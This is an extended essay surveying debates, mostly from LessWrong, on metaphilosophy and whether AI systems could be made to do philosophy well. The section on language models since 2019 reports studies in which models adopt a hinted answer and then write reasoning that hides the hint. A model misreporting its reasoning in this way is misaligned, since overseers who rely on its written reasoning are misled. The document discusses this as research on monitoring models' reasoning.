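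A participant in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that an answer is good when it seems intuitive, consistent and parsimonious after enough reflection, which includes trying special cases and comparing the answer with evidence. They thought this informal standard was enough, because anyone who tried to work out a rigorous one first would face the same problem. A theory of agents could make the standard more exact by treating parsimony as a preference for simple hypotheses, but intuition would remain opaque reasoning at the agent's core. Another participant objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers don't converge.

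A defender of conceptual analysis, the method of finding definitions that fit people's use of a word, answered that intuitions vary less than they seem to. Most people agree that a dark grey raven would still be a raven. They disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, but that is because "sound" can mean a wave in the air or an experience. On this account, disagreements come from hidden ambiguities that more careful questions would expose. Dai asked how an AI should get its intuitions when humans disagree, when nearly all of them are wrong, or when a question is so new that they have none. These are the hard cases in philosophy, so his questions are serious for anyone who would rely on intuition alone.

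Another reply is to start with a rough standard and use it to build better ones. Its proponent compared this to compilers, the programs that turn code into machine instructions. Programmers can write a crude first compiler by hand, use it to compile a better one, and use that to compile the next. People could similarly apply ordinary norms, such as the rule against lying, to philosophy, and then use the improved philosophy to correct the norms. Ordinary life supplies many more cases to learn from than philosophy does.

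Some philosophical standards began this way. Probability theorists took the Dutch book from gambling, where it means a set of bets on which someone loses whatever happens. A person who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads, and 60 cents for the matching ticket on tails, spends $1.20 and always gets back a dollar. Few people think those prices are reasonable. A commenter who gave this example added that the risk of error grows as people apply such rules further from where they tested them, and in the Sleeping Beauty problem the betting rule no longer gives a single answer.

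Philosophers seldom get a signal as clear as the crashing programs that alert programmers to a bad compiler. Even in programming, a flaw can survive every new version. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could insert a secret back door into each later compiler it builds, without any trace in that compiler's source code. If the starting standard in philosophy is biased, the standards chosen with it could inherit the bias. The person who proposed bootstrapping acknowledged that only some circular-looking arguments can be made valid, and also found the matter confusing.

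The last reply is to accept that there may be no final standard. Carlsmith says that even the standards for extending a concept consistently may be open to choice. One commenter compared philosophies with algorithms for training neural networks. Some are better than others for the problems people care about, but nobody expects one to be best for all problems. Another commenter distinguished uncertainty about a question that has an objective answer from indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. A woman who can't choose between one half and one third might be undecided in this sense, with no further fact to discover.

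This reply stops the regress, but it means that two people who begin with different standards can each complete a search without making a mistake and end up with different computations. Each could still criticise the other for being inconsistent or for failing by the other's own standards.

The objection shows that the proposal is incomplete as a theory of philosophical reasoning. Searching can still be useful, since Turing searched successfully without first settling what makes a definition good. The proposal helps people locate a disagreement, and does so precisely in Sleeping Beauty, but it doesn't explain how to resolve one. A programmer who wanted to build a philosopher from it would have to supply both the standard for judging candidates and a way to generate them.

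### Matching an intuitive algorithm

The LessWrong post *Dissolving philosophy* uses agreement with human judgement as the standard for a definition. Its example is the search for a definition of justice in Plato's *Republic*. Someone proposes that justice is paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a man who borrowed a sword from a friend who is now in a rage and wants to kill people. Returning the sword would pay the debt, but nobody thinks it would be just. The post treats the definition as an algorithm that predicts what people will judge to be just, and the sword case as a test it fails.

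On this view, "What is justice?" becomes "What algorithm does our brain use when we intuitively consider something just or unjust?" Let h(x) be the judgement that a calm and disinterested person makes about a case x, and p(x) the output of the proposed algorithm. The philosopher looks for cases where p(x) and h(x) differ, and changes p until she can't find any more such cases. The post's author thinks that an algorithm that predicts another very well is more or less the same algorithm.

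A commenter doubted that this differs from clearing up a definition. The author replied that people can argue about definitions forever, while algorithms work or don't. He had once memorised the definition behind a calculus method and still failed a test, because he couldn't solve ten equations in the time allowed. This is a fair point about usefulness, but the approach is informal about whose judgement h is. The post doesn't define when a person is calm and disinterested enough, and another commenter pointed out that different people's brains may not run the same algorithm. Good predictions also don't fully determine the algorithm, since two algorithms can agree on every case that philosophers have tried and disagree on the next one.

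A harder problem is that h can be wrong. After five heads in a row, many people feel that tails is due, and a perfect model of their intuition would reproduce the mistake. One commenter noted that when someone departs from the rules of logic, we conclude that the person is wrong and keep the rules. They recommended finding out what an intuition is vaguely getting at, then building an exact concept that does the job better. This describes Turing's work well, but matching intuitions can't establish which concept is better. Dai wants such a standard too. He told another commenter that he was mainly interested in how philosophical reasoning should ideally work, since humans do a lot of bad philosophy and an AI that copied them would do the same.

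### Finding the right concepts

Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won a prize in a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, goes furthest towards a mathematical definition. Ruthenis equates philosophical reasoning with finding an ontology, by which he means a small set of concepts that describes a whole domain and predicts it fairly accurately. In chemistry, these concepts include atoms, molecules and reactions. The old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, was a bad ontology. Its supporters had to give phlogiston positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, which gain weight when they burn.

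The formal version borrows from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a system, and let H be a summary. H is a good summary if, once someone knows H, the detailed facts carry no further information about one another:

P(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. Before the first toss, the chance that the second will be heads is 50%. If the first toss is heads, the chance for the second rises to 82%, because the coin is probably the one that favours heads. But someone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second toss from the first. So H is the identity of the coin. In Ruthenis's example, the details are small patches of a spinning gear, and H includes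 the gear's material and speed of rotation. He allows the details to be only approximately independent given H.

Under this definition, finding H from L is philosophical reasoning, while using an H that people already have is ordinary thinking, however difficult. An engineer who estimates how a reactor fault would affect nuclear policy worldwide is doing ordinary thinking, because other people have already worked out the levels of description involved. The definition covers far more than academic philosophy, including the search for a new theory of matter in physics.

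An advantage of Ruthenis's proposal is that anyone with enough data can test whether H makes the details independent. He also adopts Wentworth's hypothesis that any efficient agent would arrive at roughly the same abstractions, whatever its goals. If that is true, people and machines could converge on concepts without first agreeing on philosophy. He treats lasting disagreement about H, as in psychology, as a sign that nobody has found the right H.

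The definition leaves two things unformalized. Ruthenis says that how to choose L, the facts to be explained, is an open question, though one might look for sets of facts that have a useful H. He also has no algorithm for finding H, but he suspects people use something like "babble-and-prune", in which they try many ways of dividing up a domain and discard those that fail, helped by shortcuts nobody has identified.

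The choice of L matters most in ethics. Ruthenis treats moral philosophy as the same process applied to people's moral feelings, and he accepts that an "ought" enters when someone decides which feelings to include. For example, a society working out its values might leave out those of violent criminals. After that choice, summarising the rest is a descriptive task, but the independence condition gives no reason for leaving anyone out. The condition doesn't help with Sleeping Beauty either. Both sides already accept the same coin, days and 1,500 awakenings, and they can agree on every concept needed to describe the experiment while still disagreeing about which awakenings to count.

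## Philosophy as a slow, open-ended process of problem solving

Describing philosophy as a search for a computation does not explain how people come up with candidates or choose among them. The other descriptions in Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* concern how people do both. He presents them as overlapping ways of looking at philosophy, not as a definition. They portray philosophy as very general, painfully slow and without a recognisable end, which leads him to doubt that developers can get a machine to do philosophy by training it to imitate philosophers.

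### Unfamiliar cases

Dai traces confusion to unfamiliarity, which also makes machine-learning systems fail when their inputs differ from their training data, a problem called distributional shift. For example, the formula y = x fits the four data points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each point. At x = 10, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives 5,050. Since both fit the data, the prediction depends on which formulas the learner favours.

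People have the same problem, but Dai thinks they can sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they have learned from, and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. One of his examples is the puzzle "Torture vs Dust Specks", which asks whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a speck of dust in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. We learn from ordinary life that small harms add up and that torture is far worse than an irritated eye, but we never have to choose between those lessons on this scale. Dai thinks philosophical reasoning gives people at least a chance of extending their values to such cases in a principled way, while machine-learning algorithms extrapolate "in an essentially random way". His claim about algorithms is weaker than his point about noticing, and was too strong even in 2019, because learning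 algorithms do favour some patterns over others, often the simpler ones.

But the commenter who explained confusion as a spread of confidence has a good reply. Suppose the observer of the coin starts out 90% sure that it always lands heads and divides the other 10% evenly among all possible biases. After a thousand heads, she puts the chance of tails on the next toss at about one in nine million. If the coin then lands tails, she has to drop "always heads" altogether, and the probability she gives to another tails jumps to about one in 500.

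So a Bayesian with a wide enough range of hypotheses can detect some kinds of unfamiliarity without doing any philosophy, because something happens that her favoured hypothesis had ruled out. But nothing unexpected happens in the dust-speck puzzle, and a person can know every fact in it and still be at a loss. Another commenter suggested that people who meet a complicated pattern assume they have treated two things as one, and try to separate them. For instance, a graph of adult heights looks simpler once someone draws separate curves for men and women. This would explain why philosophers so often look for ambiguities, though the approach only helps when there is an ambiguity to find.

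### Working on methods

Dai suggests that philosophy may even be a fully general way of solving problems, since we seem to have no reason to think it isn't. This argument is weak, because the long list of unsolved problems is equally consistent with philosophy never solving some of them. His claim that philosophy is slow is better supported. A person who spends a lifetime on a philosophical problem has little chance of reaching justified confidence in an answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years without finishing. Dai thinks this slowness explains why people still handle new situations badly even though they seem to have a general method for them.

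If philosophical problems take that long to solve, people should spend the time on methods rather than on single questions. Suppose philosophers need a hundred years to answer each question of some kind directly, but could spend five hundred years finding a method that answers each one in a year. Ten questions would take a thousand years directly and 510 years with the method. Dai thinks philosophers have historically worked in roughly this way. They worked out logic instead of proving theorems one by one, and they studied how science should work while leaving particular discoveries to scientists. Applying the same policy to philosophical questions leads to metaphilosophy.

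Commenters doubted that moving up to metaphilosophy makes anything easier. One asked what we would think of a person who said he couldn't understand mathematics and would work on meta-mathematics instead. Another argued that automating something can be harder than doing it. Walking is easier than programming a robot to walk, and discovering electricity was easier than explaining how any reasoner could have discovered it and been confident of it. This commenter instead expected philosophers to first solve many particular problems at a high technical level, then notice a few techniques that keep producing the solutions, and then find reasons to expect those techniques to work on new problems.

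Dai answered that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, a programmer can give an AI a good decision theory without understanding every complicated decision it will later make. He also said that people can already do philosophy, though slowly, so they are not starting from nothing. He thought the project had a small chance of a large benefit, and that somebody had to try it, if only to produce evidence that the problem is hard.

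### Whether philosophy answers anything

One commenter raised a different objection, that philosophers are good at asking questions but bad at answering them. On this view, their job is to separate a manageable part of a big question and hand it to a science. The commenter cited "Mary's room", Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. It helps people ask whether she learns something when she first sees red, but the commenter thought none of the proposed answers came close to being satisfactory. Commenters then argued at length, without agreeing, about whether knowing what red looks like is like knowing how to ride a bicycle.

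Others replied that philosophers propose answers all the time, usually just after finding a flaw in someone else's, but can't convince one another. Physicists reach agreement more easily, but a temporary consensus has little value if it is wrong, and physicists eventually had to stop treating Newton's laws as final. Another comment said the difference is that philosophers generate many hypotheses and can refute few of them, so the number of credible answers tends to grow.

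The objection has only limited force against Dai, because dividing a question into parts that others have methods to answer is close to what he means by working on methods. It counts more against the idea that philosophy can solve anything. No science is in a position to answer whether insects matter morally, so if philosophers only prepare questions for others, that question will stay unanswered.

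### Complexity and debate

Dai also describes philosophy in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a problem demands as it gets larger. The class NP contains problems whose answers are quick to check even when they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku. Dai compares mathematics to NP because a finished proof is easy to check. Harder classes involve alternating choices, as when a chess player asks whether she has a move such that, for every reply, she has another move that wins. Each further "for every reply" adds a level to the polynomial hierarchy, and most computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below.

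Debate has the same structure, with a claim, an objection and an answer to the objection. A theorem describes what a judge could learn from an idealised debate of limited length between two AIs, but Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical question. He also allows difficulty to be measured by how long a particular person, group or civilisation would take to solve a problem. By any measure, he argues, a method that can solve every problem in a large class must take as much effort as the hardest problem in that class.

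One commenter rejected this inference because philosophers only have to work out how to solve a problem, not solve the worst cases themselves. Yudkowsky's definition of a won chess position supports the commenter, since it is short even though applying it from the opening move would take too long. Dai's inference therefore holds for philosophers who answer every question directly, but by his own account philosophers have mostly looked for methods. Finding a method might still take an unlimited number of rounds.

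One old definition of knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman glances at a clock that shows three o'clock, and it is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, yet most people hesitate to call it knowledge. Edmund Gettier published counterexamples of this kind in 1963. A commenter says the definition had stood for 2,300 years by then, though it is doubtful that philosophers had agreed on it for so long. Still, cases like the clock were always available, and hardly anyone had thought to use them against the definition.

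This kind of surprise cannot happen in a formal proof because the permitted steps are fixed in advance. In philosophy, somebody can always think of a reason to reject a step that everyone had accepted, and then somebody else can undermine that reason. The commenter who described philosophy as "weakly verifiable argumentation" left open how it ends. Philosophers might eventually find axioms they cannot reach today, or they might go on forever judging the strength of arguments by a sense that nobody can write down.

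### A machine that may revise its answer

Dai's last comparison is with the General Turing Machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defines in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. On the machines theorists usually study in this area, a program can add digits to its output but never alter those it has already printed. On Schmidhuber's machine, a program can also move back along the output, overwrite a digit and delete the last one. The program need never stop. Its output converges if every digit changes only a finite number of times, and the digits that remain are the answer.

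This lets a machine solve, in a weak sense, the problem that Turing proved no ordinary procedure can solve, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. The General Turing Machine works as follows:

1. Print "no".
2. Run the given program one step at a time on a separate tape.
3. If the program stops, replace "no" with "yes".

For a program that counts down from ten and stops, the machine outputs "no" for a few steps and then "yes" forever. For a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, it outputs "no" until the program finds such a number, which may never happen. If no such number exists, the "no" was right from the start. Otherwise it is wrong and will change to "yes" at some unknown step. The output is eventually right in both cases, but only a "yes" is ever known to be final.

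Waiting longer does not reliably show whether a program will ever stop. One Turing machine with only five states and two symbols runs for 47,176,870 steps on a blank tape and then stops, so anyone who had accepted "no, it never stops" as the final answer after forty million steps would have been wrong. No algorithm can compute a safe waiting time for every program either. If one could, people could decide whether any program stops by running it for that long, and Turing proved that no general method can decide this.

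Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* introduced the idea underlying Schmidhuber's machine. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered an algorithm that produces an endless series of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if, from some point on, all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, allowed a procedure to "change its mind" any finite number of times and did not require any way of telling when it had finished. People who always act on the latest answer will then make only a finite number of mistakes, though they can never be sure that they have made the last one.

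Putnam also worked out exactly which yes-or-no questions such a procedure can answer. Roughly, each answer must have a list of possible grounds, and checking must eventually refute every false ground and never refute a true one. The procedure goes through the grounds for "yes" and "no" alternately and prints the answer that belongs to the earliest ground it has not yet refuted. If the true answer is "yes", checking eventually refutes every ground for "no" but leaves at least one ground for "yes", so the procedure settles on "yes".

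He treated questions separately if the number of changes has a known limit. The program that tests for stopping changes its output at most once, so a "yes" is final. If philosophers knew that opinion on a question could reverse at most five times, they could consider it settled after the fifth reversal. They know no such limit for any question they still argue about.

### Trusting an answer that may change

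Dai takes from the comparison that people can keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive and never really know when they have reached a correct answer. A philosopher can still judge how far to trust an answer by finding out how many able people have tried to refute it and whether the recent objections are weaker than the early ones, which is better evidence than the answer's age alone. This offers little reassurance to someone about to do something irreversible, since a procedure that makes only a finite number of mistakes can still make a permanent one at the start.

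The comparison also assumes that philosophy will converge, and that it will converge on the truth. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine, even in the limit, whether an arbitrary program's output will converge. Suppose a machine U could do this. Then we could build a machine T that runs U on a given program, keeps changing its own output while U's current output is "converges", and leaves its output alone while U's is "does not converge". When T runs on its own description, its output never converges if U settles on "converges", and does converge if U settles on "does not converge", so U is wrong in both cases. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Somebody might still prove that a particular process converges, but nobody has done so for philosophy.

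Some philosophers of science judge methods of inference by whether they would converge to the truth across a range of possible situations. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin 2024) reviews this tradition and traces it to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. According to *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Peirce hoped that inquiry would settle on the truth as evidence accumulates, even if it never yielded certainty. Unlike the search for a computation, this tradition offers a standard for comparing methods that doesn't appeal to intuition.

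Eventual convergence on the truth is a demanding standard for the hard cases. Since observations cannot reveal whether insects matter morally, a method that relies only on observations would give the same answer in a world where they matter and in an otherwise identical world where they don't, so it would be wrong in one of them however long it ran. In Putnam's terms, no check is certain to expose the false ground. A defender could reply that moral truths, like those of arithmetic, cannot vary between otherwise identical worlds. Convergence would then have to come from better reasoning rather than more evidence, and nobody has proved that reasoning leads everyone to the same conclusions.

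Convergence also allows any behaviour in the short run. A method that gives absurd answers for a million years and correct ones afterwards still converges. Researchers in this tradition therefore also compare methods by how quickly they converge and how rarely they retract an answer. People who have to decide something this century would care about both.

### Why imitation might fail

Dai asks what someone would do with a General Turing Machine that was the only means of solving many important problems. The best option would be to find out how it works and build copies. Failing that, the owner would surround it with layers of protection, which for philosophy means measures such as halting technological progress. A third option is to train a machine-learning model to imitate the machine's visible behavior. Dai's objection that nobody could check such an imitation applies here too, and he adds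 that the machine may have unobservable internal states.

An unchecked imitation of the program that tests for stopping can go badly wrong. Suppose that engineers record the tester's output for a million steps on each of a thousand programs, none of which stops in that time. A model that always prints "no" would reproduce the record perfectly, but it would be useless because it never runs the programs.

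*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* offers a more concrete model of the philosophical process that an imitator would have to reproduce. A person proposes ideas, arguments and counterarguments, some of which come to mind more readily than others, and evaluates the ones she has. What she has considered so far changes some hidden state in her, which alters both what she proposes next and how she evaluates it. For example, someone who has understood the stopped clock case starts to check whether each definition of knowledge allows lucky guesses, and becomes more skeptical of new ones.

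Dai doubts that it would be safe to approximate the evaluation of arguments with machine learning and then have a computer search for the arguments that score best. If a computer searches through a million arguments of which ten are sound, and the evaluator accepts all ten but also one in ten thousand of the rest, it accepts about 110 arguments, only about 9% of which are sound. As the search widens, the evaluator's mistakes make up a larger share of the results.

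Leaving out the way people propose ideas can do harm even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Suppose a question has ten independent arguments on each side, and each argument rightly doubles the odds in favour of its side. Someone who starts at even odds and considers all twenty will end at even odds. A system that happens to find eight arguments for and four against will end at sixteen to one in favour, or about 94%, even though it judged each argument correctly.

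Dai thought that proposing and the hidden state would be "very hard or impossible" for machine learning to capture. There is little data on how people come up with new arguments, and the hidden state does not appear in the data at all.

### Language models since 2019

Dai wrote before language models could produce ten objections to a theory on request. Current models do this readily, so the weakest form of his claim, that machines could not propose arguments, has failed. But he described a harder task, in which an imitator would have to propose each argument about as often as good human thinkers would come to it. That includes arguments nobody has made yet, and generating those is a separate difficulty. Most appearances of Gettier's counterexamples in a library of philosophy are repetitions of his original publication.

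Evaluation now looks like the harder part, because people still have no independent check on the arguments that models supply. This is nearly the reverse of what Dai found tempting in 2019.

Language models and human philosophers both have a hidden state, but the model's is more accessible. A standard language model does not change its stored parameters during a conversation, so anything it carries from one word to the next can in principle be recalculated from those parameters and the text so far. Its developers can record every number involved, although they understand few of them. Nobody has such access to a philosopher's brain. But recording the model's state does not show whether it plays the same role as a human's, which is Dai's worry.

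His word "impossible" is still too strong, since people often infer hidden things from visible ones. Someone who watches enough tosses can work out which of two biased coins is in use. Similarly, we can learn something about how an argument changed a philosopher by reading her later papers. The inference fails when two hidden states would have led to the same papers and would lead to different answers only on a question that has not come up. People would most want to use the imitator on such questions.

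Developers also train models to write out reasoning before they answer, but researchers dispute how much of a model's reasoning this text shows. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint about the answer to a question. Models often switch to the hinted answer and then write a justification that does not mention the hint. Some researchers argue, however, that when a task is too long for a model to do without writing, the written steps must contain at least part of the reasoning, so reading them is informative even if they are incomplete.

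Philosophy may fall on the less favourable side of this dispute. A model needs intermediate results to do a long calculation, but it can arrive at "insects matter morally" in a single step and then write any of a dozen respectable arguments for it. Human philosophers do this too, and most of what they publish argues for a conclusion they had already reached. A model that learned to reason from such papers would mainly learn how people defend their views.

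One commenter proposed treating language models as debates and studying which positions they drift towards if left to continue. For example, a researcher could let a model argue with itself about the dust specks until its answer stops changing. The commenter suspected that a position the model never leaves might be closer to dogma than to philosophy. Schmidhuber's definition has the same gap, because convergence only means that the output stops changing, but a machine solves a problem only if it stops at the right answer.

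Another proposal in the comments on the post was to build a series of improving models of philosophy and test them against one another and against human reasoning held out of the training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take actions that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai thought this method could easily miss errors, because all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody had yet thought to test. Models built before 1969, when philosophers began to discuss Newcomb's problem, could have agreed on every question about rational choice then in print without ever being tested on it. He considered it safer to put some of the best researchers and philosophers somewhere they could think without time pressure, and to let them decide when to hand work over to a machine.

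## Whether the problem is defined well enough to research

Giving good researchers time to think about metaphilosophy, as Dai suggests, helps only if they can tell what they should find out. In September 2023, several critics doubted that they could, in comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, where Dai had asked why almost nobody else works on the subject. Some suspected that there is no such problem, while others thought the problem was real but that people should begin somewhere else.

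### Whether the category is too broad

Dai wrote that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", because anyone who keeps asking where the methods for a hard problem come from will eventually get there. Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, thought this was a bad sign. He argued that if thinking hard enough about anything leads to metaphilosophy, the category contains everything, and that people who rely on such a category are usually confused. He added that he didn't necessarily mean Dai.

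Another participant saw the same fault in arguments about whether our universe is a computer simulation. Supporters can make the hypothesis general enough to fit any observation, but then it gives us no reason to expect one observation over another. A narrower version could matter, but they would have to defend it separately.

A broad category can still be useful. Turing's definition of computation covers long division, chess programs and weather forecasts, and the limits he proved apply to all of them. Dai defines philosophy as work on confusing questions, which excludes long division and the search for life on Europa. But this definition groups questions together because they lack an agreed method, and they may have nothing else in common. Idiopathic diseases, those with no known cause, are also a clear enough category, but researchers don't look for one cure for all of them.

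Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of agents, suspects that philosophy consists of the areas where people have no consensus about what would count as success, and that they may lack one for partly coincidental reasons. Dai answers that humans seem to have a general method, which they understand poorly, for making slow progress on very different confusing problems. His modest aims for metaphilosophy include finding out whether philosophical problems share anything besides the lack of a method, and finding explicit methods for some of them. His most ambitious aim is to make explicit everything people do, or should do, when they face a problem they don't understand, though he accepts that this may be impossible.

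If Kosoy is right, nobody will achieve the ambitious aim, but people could still find methods for particular questions, as Turing did. Another commenter's more cautious proposal was to start with a set of interesting questions and see later whether they form a natural group, instead of starting with the word "metaphilosophy" and looking for questions to put under it.

### Starting from a theory of agents

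Kosoy would rather begin with a theory of agents, a mathematical account of systems that learn about the world and act in it. Researchers could then use the theory to model an agent thinking about a philosophical question, and each such model would solve a special case of metaphilosophy. For example, a model might describe an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Researchers might also prove that certain learning systems turn into a particular type of agent, which would model how an agent becomes more coherent.

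Her other example is an agent that puts its intuitive knowledge, perhaps about its own values, into a formal language. She sees this as translation from an opaque internal language into one that others can observe. An experienced baker, for instance, can feel when dough is ready long before being able to state a rule such as "press it with a finger, and bake it if the dent fills slowly". The rule is a good translation if it picks out the same dough that the baker would by touch.

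Developing a theory of agents is itself a philosophical problem, so Kosoy needs some way to judge a solution. She proposed the informal standard of intuitiveness, consistency and parsimony, because people who began with metaphilosophy would also have to judge their solution informally. Turing succeeded without a general theory of definitions, which supports her.

Dai's experience suggests the opposite. He turned to metaphilosophy after getting stuck on probability and decision theory, which any theory of agents would include. But he made little progress on metaphilosophy either, so his experience is weak evidence about which problem is easier.

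A theory of agents might also omit what Dai most wants, a way to improve on human philosophy. Just as the baker can check her rule against what she feels with her fingers, an agent can check a statement of its values against its own reactions. But if those reactions are mistaken, an accurate statement of them will preserve the mistake. Metaphilosophy could have a similar limit. One commenter warned that it might only explain where philosophical problems come from, without solving them.

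### Reasoning without feedback

Leahy also thinks people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep testing them against the world. If each step of an argument has a 95% chance of being right, an argument with twenty steps has about a 36% chance of containing no mistake. If an experiment after every fifth step would reveal any error so far, the reasoner never has to redo more than five steps.

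Physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to get such evidence. Leahy expects that understanding philosophy will require something equivalent, such as creating institutions, building new technology or persuading people. He said that building a company and debating in public had cleared up more of his confusion, including confusion about his own values, than reading and thinking could have in the same time.

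Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever done it successfully. Leahy replied that it was more natural to ask the opposite, namely what people can make progress on without constant contact with reality. He described his own experience but did not name a philosophical question that anyone had settled this way.

Mathematics is one answer to Leahy's question. Mathematicians follow arguments with hundreds of steps and no experiments, because the rules of proof expose mistakes. So long reasoning needs some kind of check, but not necessarily an observation. Philosophy has neither experiments nor rules as strict as those of proof, so Leahy's warning is a reason both to distrust existing philosophy and to want better rules.

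Practical success can also hide a philosophical error. Leahy believes good philosophy should make people stronger, and that someone who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to win over billionaires and build organisations that last for generations. Yet companies that traded in slaves prospered for generations. Their owners learned quickly when they had misjudged a price or a voyage, but their profits and losses did not show them that the trade was wrong.

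The commenter who used the Dutch book as an example made a milder version of the argument. People learn rules of thumb in areas where they find out whether they were right, then apply them to questions where they can't. Socrates often argued like this. When asking whether virtue differs between men and women, he pointed out that health and strength are the same thing in both, and suggested that virtue might be too. The commenter thought this was a good description of how people do philosophy, though the method can easily go wrong. On this view, good philosophers have sound rules from elsewhere, a feeling for when to use them, and some luck.

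Dai said this didn't match his own history. He came to probability puzzles and decision theory through ideas such as the universal prior, and the only borrowed rule he could identify was roughly "computer science is cool, lets try to apply it to philosophical problems". He thought this rule was too coarse to explain detailed philosophical reasoning or to help anyone make an AI good at philosophy.

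Socrates' argument has the same weakness. The comparison with health suggests an answer, but someone still has to decide whether virtue is like health in the relevant way. But the commenter was proposing a theory of what philosophers do, and developing that theory is work on metaphilosophy.

### Whether there is a correct way to do philosophy

Leahy's other, more basic doubt is that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people may be making things up under the influence of their background. He conceded that there might be something deep to find, as there was with computation. Dai called Leahy's suggestion "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

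A commenter then argued that the suggestion makes the problem more urgent. If philosophy has correct methods, a more intelligent machine might discover them. If it doesn't, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand decisions to machines, because the machines will have no correct methods to discover. Leahy agreed this was reasonable, but thought people could best act on it by gaining time and improving coordination.

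Another commenter explained why an AI might not pick our methods by default. Alignment researchers already expect that a powerful mind could have almost any goals, and its starting probabilities and decision theory may vary just as widely. Suppose two AIs find evidence that multiplies the odds of a claim by ten. If one initially gave the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance, it now gives it about 1%. If the other started at 1 in 10, it is now at about 53%. Both have followed the rules of probability, so people who care which AI they get will have to choose its starting probabilities or have it learn them from humans.

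Dai argues against the stronger view that philosophical claims are never true or false. That view is itself a philosophical claim, so by its own standard it could not be true. His objection doesn't apply to the view that some philosophical questions have true answers while others depend on a choice.

Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral philosophy, thinks Dai overestimates the difficulty because he mistakes indecision for uncertainty. The two can feel alike, but a patient who is uncertain whether a drug will work should look for evidence, while a student who can't decide between nursing and carpentry may already know everything relevant and just have to choose. Gloor follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in thinking that philosophers should lay out the options clearly, including the different questions people might ask, rather than supply a theory.

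Gloor applies this to metaphilosophy too. Some philosophers seek clarity in this way, while others rely on notions such as "objective reasons", which he thinks will always be obscure. He regards these as two different games that people have to choose between. He noted that nearly all prominent alignment researchers in his community prefer the first. If developers solved alignment in an ambitious way and let those researchers label the training data, he expected to be satisfied with the resulting philosophy.

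He could be right about some of Dai's questions. But philosophers often disagree about whether a particular question calls for evidence or for a choice. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. People who keep investigating a matter of choice waste time, but people who simply choose an answer to a factual question may choose wrongly and stop looking. And someone who believes in objective reasons would have little cause to be satisfied with an AI taught only by people who reject such reasons.

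### Philosophy as one more science

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who held Oxford's Wykeham chair of logic, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people, including philosophers, believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes his view and discusses what it would imply for AI.

According to the post, Williamson regards philosophy as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and theoretical physics may be closer to it than to experimental physics. Philosophers seek knowledge by methods not starkly different from those of other scientists, and they study things, not just words or concepts. A philosopher of knowledge studies knowledge itself, as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". Williamson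 also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, rather than through a series of isolated visionaries.

According to the post, Williamson usually takes a supposed difference between philosophy and science and argues that it misdescribes one of them or is unimportant. For example, if someone says that scientists do experiments while philosophers only think, a defender of Williamson can answer that mathematicians don't do experiments either.

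The author reasons that if Williamson is right, an AI that could automate the natural and formal sciences could also automate philosophy, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional. An AI that can carry out scientific methods should also manage philosophical ones, because the two overlap so much. And if philosophers progress in small steps, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. The author had leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but now thinks, without being confident, that Dai is more likely to be right.

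The conclusion depends on AI being able to automate all the sciences, and AI may handle some of them much sooner than others. Philosophy could be an ordinary science and still be one of the last to be automated. Suppose AI makes physics ten times as fast as it is today and philosophy five times as fast. After ten years, physicists will have done a century's work and philosophers half a century's. That gap could be dangerous if the new physics leads to decisions that depend on philosophy that hasn't been done yet.

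Critics have also doubted that it matters whether philosophy counts as a science. One replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all still sounded plausible. This critic argues that how clearly an AI can find out it has made a mistake is what matters for automation, and that philosophy offers much less of this feedback whether or not it is called a science.

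A commenter on the April post argued that philosophy differs from other fields in how it treats concepts. Physicists and mathematicians agree on definitions and then rely on them, while philosophers also study how people form concepts, and must use concepts to do so. The reply was that this is a difference of degree, because all scientists understand the world through concepts that might mislead them. Another reader thought parthood was much harder to separate from our concept of it than birds are from our concept of birds.

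### Formal models

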